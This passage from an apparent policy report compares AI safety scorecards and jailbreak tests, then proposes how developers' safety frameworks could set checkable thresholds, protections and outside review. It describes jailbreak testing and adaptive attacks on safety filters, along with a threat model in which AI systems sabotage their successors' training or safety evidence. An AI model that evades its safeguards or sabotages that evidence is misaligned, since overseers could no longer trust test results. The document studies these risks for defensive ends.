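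GAO and FAR.AI also tested different products. GAO used ordinary chatbot accounts, while FAR.AI used the developers' APIs, and a company may not protect both equally. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, some companies' protections against misuse seem adequate when enabled, but it is unclear whether they are always on.

Testers with an even lower bar for success have found more failures. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses, for example with advice on targets and weapons, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. This advice was far less technical than the help with weapons that FAR.AI sought.

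Comparisons between models are more reliable than claims about how secure any one model is. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks worked far more often than its random ones, yet the success rates for Gemini and Grok across the five domains ranked in nearly the same order under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The additional jailbreaks from expert guidance came mostly where the safeguards were already weak.

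### How much the assessors rely on one another

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, and Stein-Perlman's record of published safety research to assess existential safety. Its reviewers did their own grading, but their agreement with the other two scorecards is not fully independent.

The borrowed material does not seem to have produced that agreement. Without those two domains, the remaining grades average about 2.8 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI, 2.2 for Google DeepMind, 1.2 for Meta and 0.4 for xAI. The order is the same, though OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears.

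A more serious problem is that all three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. A secretive company will do badly on all of them, and one that exaggerates its safety work could do well. FAR.AI observed the models' behaviour directly, so its results are a more independent check, though they cover only four companies.

The field is also small. David Krueger, who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, was a founding research director at UK AISI. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. People who work together may share assumptions about good practice, and a company that disagrees with those assumptions would lose marks from several assessors.

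The assessors' ties to developers vary more. GAO tested covertly, UK AISI usually needs developers' cooperation, and FAR.AI has red-teamed safeguards for Anthropic. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of how evaluators report their work, found that most reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the models.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

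A safety benchmark can measure general ability by accident. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommend focusing on safety goals that can be separated from capability.

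One reply is that a more capable model can be safer in some respects, for instance because it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. A benchmark that measures this is still useful, but a high score doesn't show that the company did any extra safety work.

The criticism also applies less to jailbreak tests, because UK AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. FAR.AI compared flagship models from leading developers and still found that their results differed sharply.

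Many evaluations have more basic faults. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, researchers at UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere reviewed 445 AI evaluations on safety and many other subjects. They found that papers often leave concepts undefined, use weak scoring methods and claim more than their evidence supports.

Companies' own tests can be hard to interpret too. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman points out that models often do well on tests of dangerous biological and cyber abilities, yet companies usually don't explain why the results show that the models are safe. In July 2025, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute likewise wrote that reasoning linking a test to the risk "is usually absent". A company can therefore earn credit for running many tests without showing what the results mean for safety.

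### Whether companies respond to scores

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They add that when one company scores well on a commitment, it is harder for others to call that commitment impractical.

The Future of Life Institute's grades give only weak support to this. The average score of the seven companies in both its July 2025 and summer 2026 editions rose from 1.40 to 1.47. Six of them improved, mostly by small amounts, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. But of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, all but Meta had lower scores by the following summer. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by just 0.03. The institute added indicators between these editions, and its reviewers may have become stricter, so the scores don't show how much the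 companies' behaviour changed.

Transparency has declined at several companies despite repeated scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored seven companies lower in 2025 than before, with drops of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Among the six companies scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Other pressures can outweigh any pressure that public scores put on companies.

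A specific, embarrassing failure may get a quicker response. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that after the test with the fictional 13-year-olds, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. But companies release new models all the time, so the test may not have prompted these releases. Approaching legal deadlines, rather than the assessments, may likewise have prompted the fuller frameworks that several companies published in 2026.

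SaferAI grades only text, so a company could raise its score by copying its competitors' best promises, without changing what its staff do or becoming any safer.

FAR.AI gave companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses it had found. Those fixes benefit users, but a developer that blocked only the attacks in FAR.AI's collection would do much better on a repeat of the test while remaining vulnerable to new attacks.

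## What a comprehensive and credible safety framework should contain

A safety framework is comprehensive if it covers everything a developer has to decide about catastrophic risk. It is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe that it would work and that the company will follow it. A company can make its framework more comprehensive by copying its competitors' commitments, but it also needs evidence, staff with real authority and outside checks to be credible. No company got higher than a B- for its framework in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

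### The 2024 grading rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for judging a framework, at a time when only four companies had published one. It includes 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. Graders give a framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

| Group | Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
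|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if the risks changed or a measure failed? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | Difficulty of the commitments, competence, resources |
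| Adherence | Compliance | Will staff follow the rules? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people responsible have what they need? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand and check the commitments? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders examine the framework regularly? | Expert review, implementation audits |

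In the rubric, "credibility" refers narrowly to whether a company can explain how its threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards together keep risk acceptable, and whether it has evidence for each step. Alaga and colleagues prefer experiments and case studies to expert agreement, because experts may share the same biases.

Robustness is how well a framework works when part of that explanation is wrong. To improve it, a company might add protections before a model reaches a threshold, or use several tests that fail in different ways. Graders should consider whether the reduction in risk justifies the burden of these measures.

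An ambitious promise can count against a company if it isn't feasible. For example, if nobody knows how to secure a model against the most powerful states, a company that relies on doing so by next year deserves a low grade.

Compliance depends on whether each task has an owner, whether staff have reasons to do it, and whether someone independent checks their work. Empowerment concerns whether anything would stop staff who want to comply, such as a lack of time or pressure from the product team.

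For transparency, a company should describe its framework in enough detail for another organisation to carry it out, much as scientists should be able to repeat a published experiment. External scrutiny includes expert reviews when the company drafts or changes the framework, to judge whether it would work, and regular audits to check whether staff follow it.

Comprehensiveness is only one of the 21 indicators. Most of the others concern whether a framework is credible in the ordinary sense, and outsiders can't judge many of them from the published text. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying more than 20 experts if possible, letting experts revise their grades after a workshop, or hiring auditors. Only auditors would see the confidential records needed to judge competence, incentives and autonomy properly.

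The rubric has no weights, and its designers advise against an overall grade. A framework that got an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even with an A for everything else. If readers insist on a total, the paper suggests multiplying the scores for the three groups. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that one framework gets 0.2 for effectiveness and 0.9 for each of the other groups, while another gets 0.6 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.60, but the lower product, 0.16 against 0.22. Multiplying therefore penalises a framework that is unlikely to work, even if it is clear and well staffed. The formula also multiplies each group's score by a weight, but the weights would scale every company's product equally, so they could not change the ranking.

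Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade would know what to improve but not how. Current frameworks contain wording that could serve as some of the missing samples.

### Risks, threat models and tolerance

#### Risks covered

In December 2025, METR found that frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's list of risks was among the broadest because it also included harmful manipulation and misaligned models.

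Anthropic's current policy contains the most useful commitment on choosing risks, which is to publish the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess in each regular Risk Report. However, Anthropic does not have to justify what it leaves out. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which METR had listed under the 2025 version. The policy gives no reason for the change, even though Claude Fable 5's cyber abilities had reportedly contributed to the model's suspension the month before. A better framework would explain each major exclusion, as Cohere's partly does, and set a date for reconsidering it.

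#### Threat models

Google DeepMind describes a sound method for building threat models. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need for those paths. Meta's 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced, gave more detail about attackers. It distinguished small groups with little skill from well-resourced experts and described what each could do with a model's help.

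Anthropic's best threat model is that AI systems a company relies on heavily could sabotage the training of their successors, or the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The company's own test results may therefore be unreliable.

None of these passages estimates how likely each step is or cites evidence that the path is realistic. Companies have good reason to keep some steps towards a biological weapon secret, but they could show those steps to outside reviewers and publish the reviewers' opinion.

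#### Risk tolerance

Companies disagree widely about how much harm counts. xAI starts at just over one hundred deaths, far below Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Alaga and colleagues use 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

Anthropic goes furthest in promising to report the risk that remains after its protections, which it must analyse for each threat model. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. But Anthropic sets no limit on the remaining risk, so it could report a 5% chance of catastrophe, argue that the benefits justified it, and still comply with its policy.

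### Thresholds, protections and tests

#### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is unusually specific about who gets help from a model, how much help counts and what to compare it with. A model crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. The baseline is what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023. The threshold does not include a test result that would show a model had crossed it.

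A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the general rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to keep accelerating. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, progress is normally 9-fold a year, and the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This definition is clear, but a company that waits to observe the doubling will strengthen its protections late. Anthropic partly addresses this by also counting a doubling that it expects.

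A framework also needs a warning level below the main threshold so that staff have time to prepare. Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes them as an improvement.

#### Matching protections

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry contain the clearest standard for jailbreak resistance. For models that could help create new biological weapons, even attackers with ample money and staff should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". This standard at least describes the attacker, whereas calling for "robust" safeguards does not.

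Anthropic's own plan at this level is weaker. The company will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, which could leave the filters no harder to break.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* sensibly requires Safeguards Reports, which explain how OpenAI designs its protections and checks that they work. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviews these reports and assesses the remaining risk before recommending whether to release a model. The reports would be more useful if OpenAI published a pass mark beforehand.

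#### Tests before release, after release and during internal use

Tests have to draw out a model's full abilities, but METR found commitments to do this in only seven of twelve frameworks. In 2024 Anthropic adopted the sensible standard of putting as much effort into this as a potential attacker would. A framework could also set a minimum amount of staff time or computing power for it.

After release, Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover all of its public models. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Its 2024 policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of other improvements, a trigger that was easier to check.

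A safety framework needs a separate rule for internal use, because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. But Anthropic could make that determination months after staff begin using the model. A stronger rule would require developers to test a model before giving it access to important internal systems.

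### Who decides, and what happens after a failure

OpenAI has one of the clearest rules about failure. It does not release a model that has reached its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and the rule does not cover what happens if a safeguard fails after release. A complete rule would specify when the company must restrict access, when it must withdraw the model, and who can authorize restoring access. A pause commitment would set similar terms for halting and resuming development.

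A framework should name the people who make those decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, and the board ordinarily learns of the decision afterwards. OpenAI's arrangement is better in one respect, because a board committee can reverse the executives' decision to release a model.

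Neither company gives its safety staff an unambiguous veto. The simplest improvement would be to require written approval from a safety officer who does not report to the head of product, and to let only the board overrule a refusal. Each company could then publish how often its board had overruled one. A safety officer can be wrong too, so an appeal to the board is better than an absolute veto.

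### Outside review, incidents and changes

#### Outside review

Google DeepMind makes a loose commitment to outside involvement, planning on its page *Frontier safety* to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Anthropic's rules are far more detailed. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation must not depend entirely on AI companies for its success. They see a nearly complete Risk Report, are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, and can criticise Anthropic as long as they don't disclose confidential details.

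A review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their comments could arrive after Anthropic has acted. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished earlier in future.

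Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. But version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, from July, was still the current policy on 2 December 2026, and it does not include them. Until Anthropic adds them, it could end the arrangement without changing its framework.

#### Incident reporting

Anthropic's best provisions on reporting are for its own staff, who can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

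However, Anthropic "may" but does not have to tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The procedure is also limited to breaches of the policy, but a serious incident can happen even when everyone has followed the rules. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) has a separate heading for being ready to respond to serious incidents. A company could adopt the European code's reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, and add a public summary and a way for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

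#### A public log of changes

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, lists what changed and usually gives a reason. For several versions, it also provides a marked-up copy showing every edit. This is the best change log of any major developer's framework, but it is weakest for version 3.0, where readers need it most because that version dropped the unilateral pause commitment. In the log, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere, and the policy page offers no marked-up copy.

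Anthropic can also publish a change on the day it takes effect. A 30-day notice period would give outsiders time to object and prevent a company from loosening a rule just before having to meet it. An exception for urgent changes that strengthen protections would keep the notice period from delaying them.

### From "robust safeguards" to a checkable clause

The table below illustrates how a company could replace a promise of "robust safeguards" with something outsiders can check. All the numbers are invented.

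| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Domain | Help with making or using biological weapons, tested with private requests that outside specialists write for each round |
| Attack budget | 3,000 attempts that pair a random request with a random attack from a large collection; then 200 hours of expert work and 48 hours of automated search, with attackers free to adapt |
| Tester | An outside organisation with no financial interest in the company, which chooses the attacks and grades the answers |
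| Maximum success rate | Below 1% of the random attempts, with 95% confidence; no adaptive attack that works on 75% of the requests |
| Deadline | Before release, then every three months and within two weeks of any major change to the safeguards |
| Consequence | No release after a failure until the model passes a new round; if a released model fails, only vetted users keep access to biology help, starting within 48 hours, and the company publishes the failure within 30 days |

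#### Why 1% takes about 300 attempts

If a jailbreak attempt has exactly a 1% chance of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need enough attempts to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That means 299 attempts without a success. Dividing 3 by the rate gives an approximate answer of 300. If one attempt succeeds, testers need 473 attempts in total to support the same claim.

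A test of this size takes little effort to run but is hard to pass, even for a model that meets the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 attempts with none succeeding only about 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would pass only about 74% of the time. A larger test is less likely to fail a model that meets the limit. With 3,000 attempts, the company can allow up to 20 to succeed and still support the claim, and the model with a 0.5% rate would pass about 92% of the time.

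The clause also has to limit retests. A model with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck each time. If its developer could take the test ten times and report only the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%. The developer should publish the results of every round and explain what it changed before each retest.

#### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The calculation gives the average success rate for attacks drawn at random from a particular collection, but a real attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 attacks, of which 50 always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the model would probably pass the larger test. But someone who kept trying different attacks would find a working one after about 200 attempts on average, and could then use it every time. An attacker who learned from the refusals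 might need fewer attempts.

Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system that uses adaptive search and compared it with participants in its bug bounties. The comparison covered eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's filters against biological misuse. According to Anthropic (2026), the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

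This is why the illustrative clause includes a separate adaptive test. Finding no jailbreak in that test would not support a 95% guarantee, because nobody knows how the next attacker's methods will compare with the testers'. Anthropic warned in an earlier report that the effectiveness of its safeguards may change as attackers and defenders adapt, so the tests need repeating.

Anthropic's work on automated red-teaming also shows that a company can set itself a fairly precise goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives a February 2026 commitment to match or exceed, by 1 January 2027, the collective ability of the company's bounty participants to find chemical and biological jailbreaks. Anthropic met the goal in October. The goal had a domain, a benchmark and a deadline, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met, and there was no penalty for missing it. The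 goal also measured how well Anthropic could attack its filters, so meeting it did not require the filters to withstand any attacks.

### Objections to precise thresholds

Anthropic argues that precise thresholds would be premature because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The developer who led the 2026 rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

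Experience supports part of this argument. Anthropic could not confidently measure the safety buffer it had promised, and predefined tests can miss a new danger or hold back a harmless model. But the argument is much stronger for capability thresholds than for jailbreak resistance. It is hard to know which laboratory questions show that a model could help someone build a weapon. It is easier to count how often a filter fails against specified attacks, and outside testers already do this. A company could set a maximum failure rate in its framework and choose the test shortly before each release, with an outside reviewer's agreement.

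Anthropic would rather ask developers for a strong argument for safety, but concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. A numerical test could be one required part of the argument.

Companies can also game a number, though vague wording is even easier to game. They might train a model on the test questions, choose weak testers, or make the model refuse nearly everything about biology. Private questions, an outside tester and a limit on refusals of harmless requests would make this harder. A company could still neglect the subjects that the clause leaves out, so its framework should have a similar clause for every domain in which it identifies a serious risk.

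A third worry is that publishing results would show attackers where a model is weak. A success rate could help someone choose which product to attack, even though it contains no instructions. Companies can reduce this risk by publishing a failure only after fixing it, with a firm time limit, and by showing the details to reviewers. Anthropic's rule on redactions would help, because the company must disclose that it has removed something from a Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason. Secrecy protects users less than it seems to, because attackers can test any released model themselves, while customers usually lack the time or skill to do so.

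On balance, these objections justify revising the numbers often and keeping the questions private, but not leaving out a number for jailbreak resistance. For overall risk tolerance, a rough range with an explanation may be the most a company can honestly give.

### Open problems

Developers can't simply adopt an existing standard for managing AI risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, compared frameworks with international standards in 2025. In February 2026 it published a longer study, in which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most AI-specific standards were written for systems with narrow uses. The researchers reviewed each stage of risk management and identified unresolved problems in all five:

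- In planning, companies have to define the intended and unintended uses of a system that can do almost anything, set safety objectives, and choose criteria for acceptable risk.
- Risk identification means finding the sources of risk, the events they could cause and the controls that already exist.
- Risk analysis requires information from inside and outside the company, and an estimate of how severe and how likely each harm is.
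- During evaluation, someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether to deploy the system.
- Mitigation can take place in the training data, in the model, in the system around it, or in the wider world.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems by cause. Some persist because scientists have not agreed on an answer, others because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and the rest because companies have not carried out measures that experts already agree on.

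This classification helps in deciding how harshly to judge a gap in a framework. Companies' risk tolerances seem to lack probabilities mostly because the science is unsettled, but a company that has no internal audit or leaves the right to stop a release unclear has failed to carry out accepted measures. A rule conflicts with established practice if it lets a company accept more risk because its competitors do, since risk managers normally ask whether a risk is acceptable in itself.

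The study offers no solutions and leaves out governance topics such as monitoring and record-keeping. It also warns against assuming that an area with few listed problems is in good shape, because researchers may not understand it well enough to say what is wrong. Three of its contributors work for SaferAI, so its agreement with SaferAI's criticisms is not fully independent.
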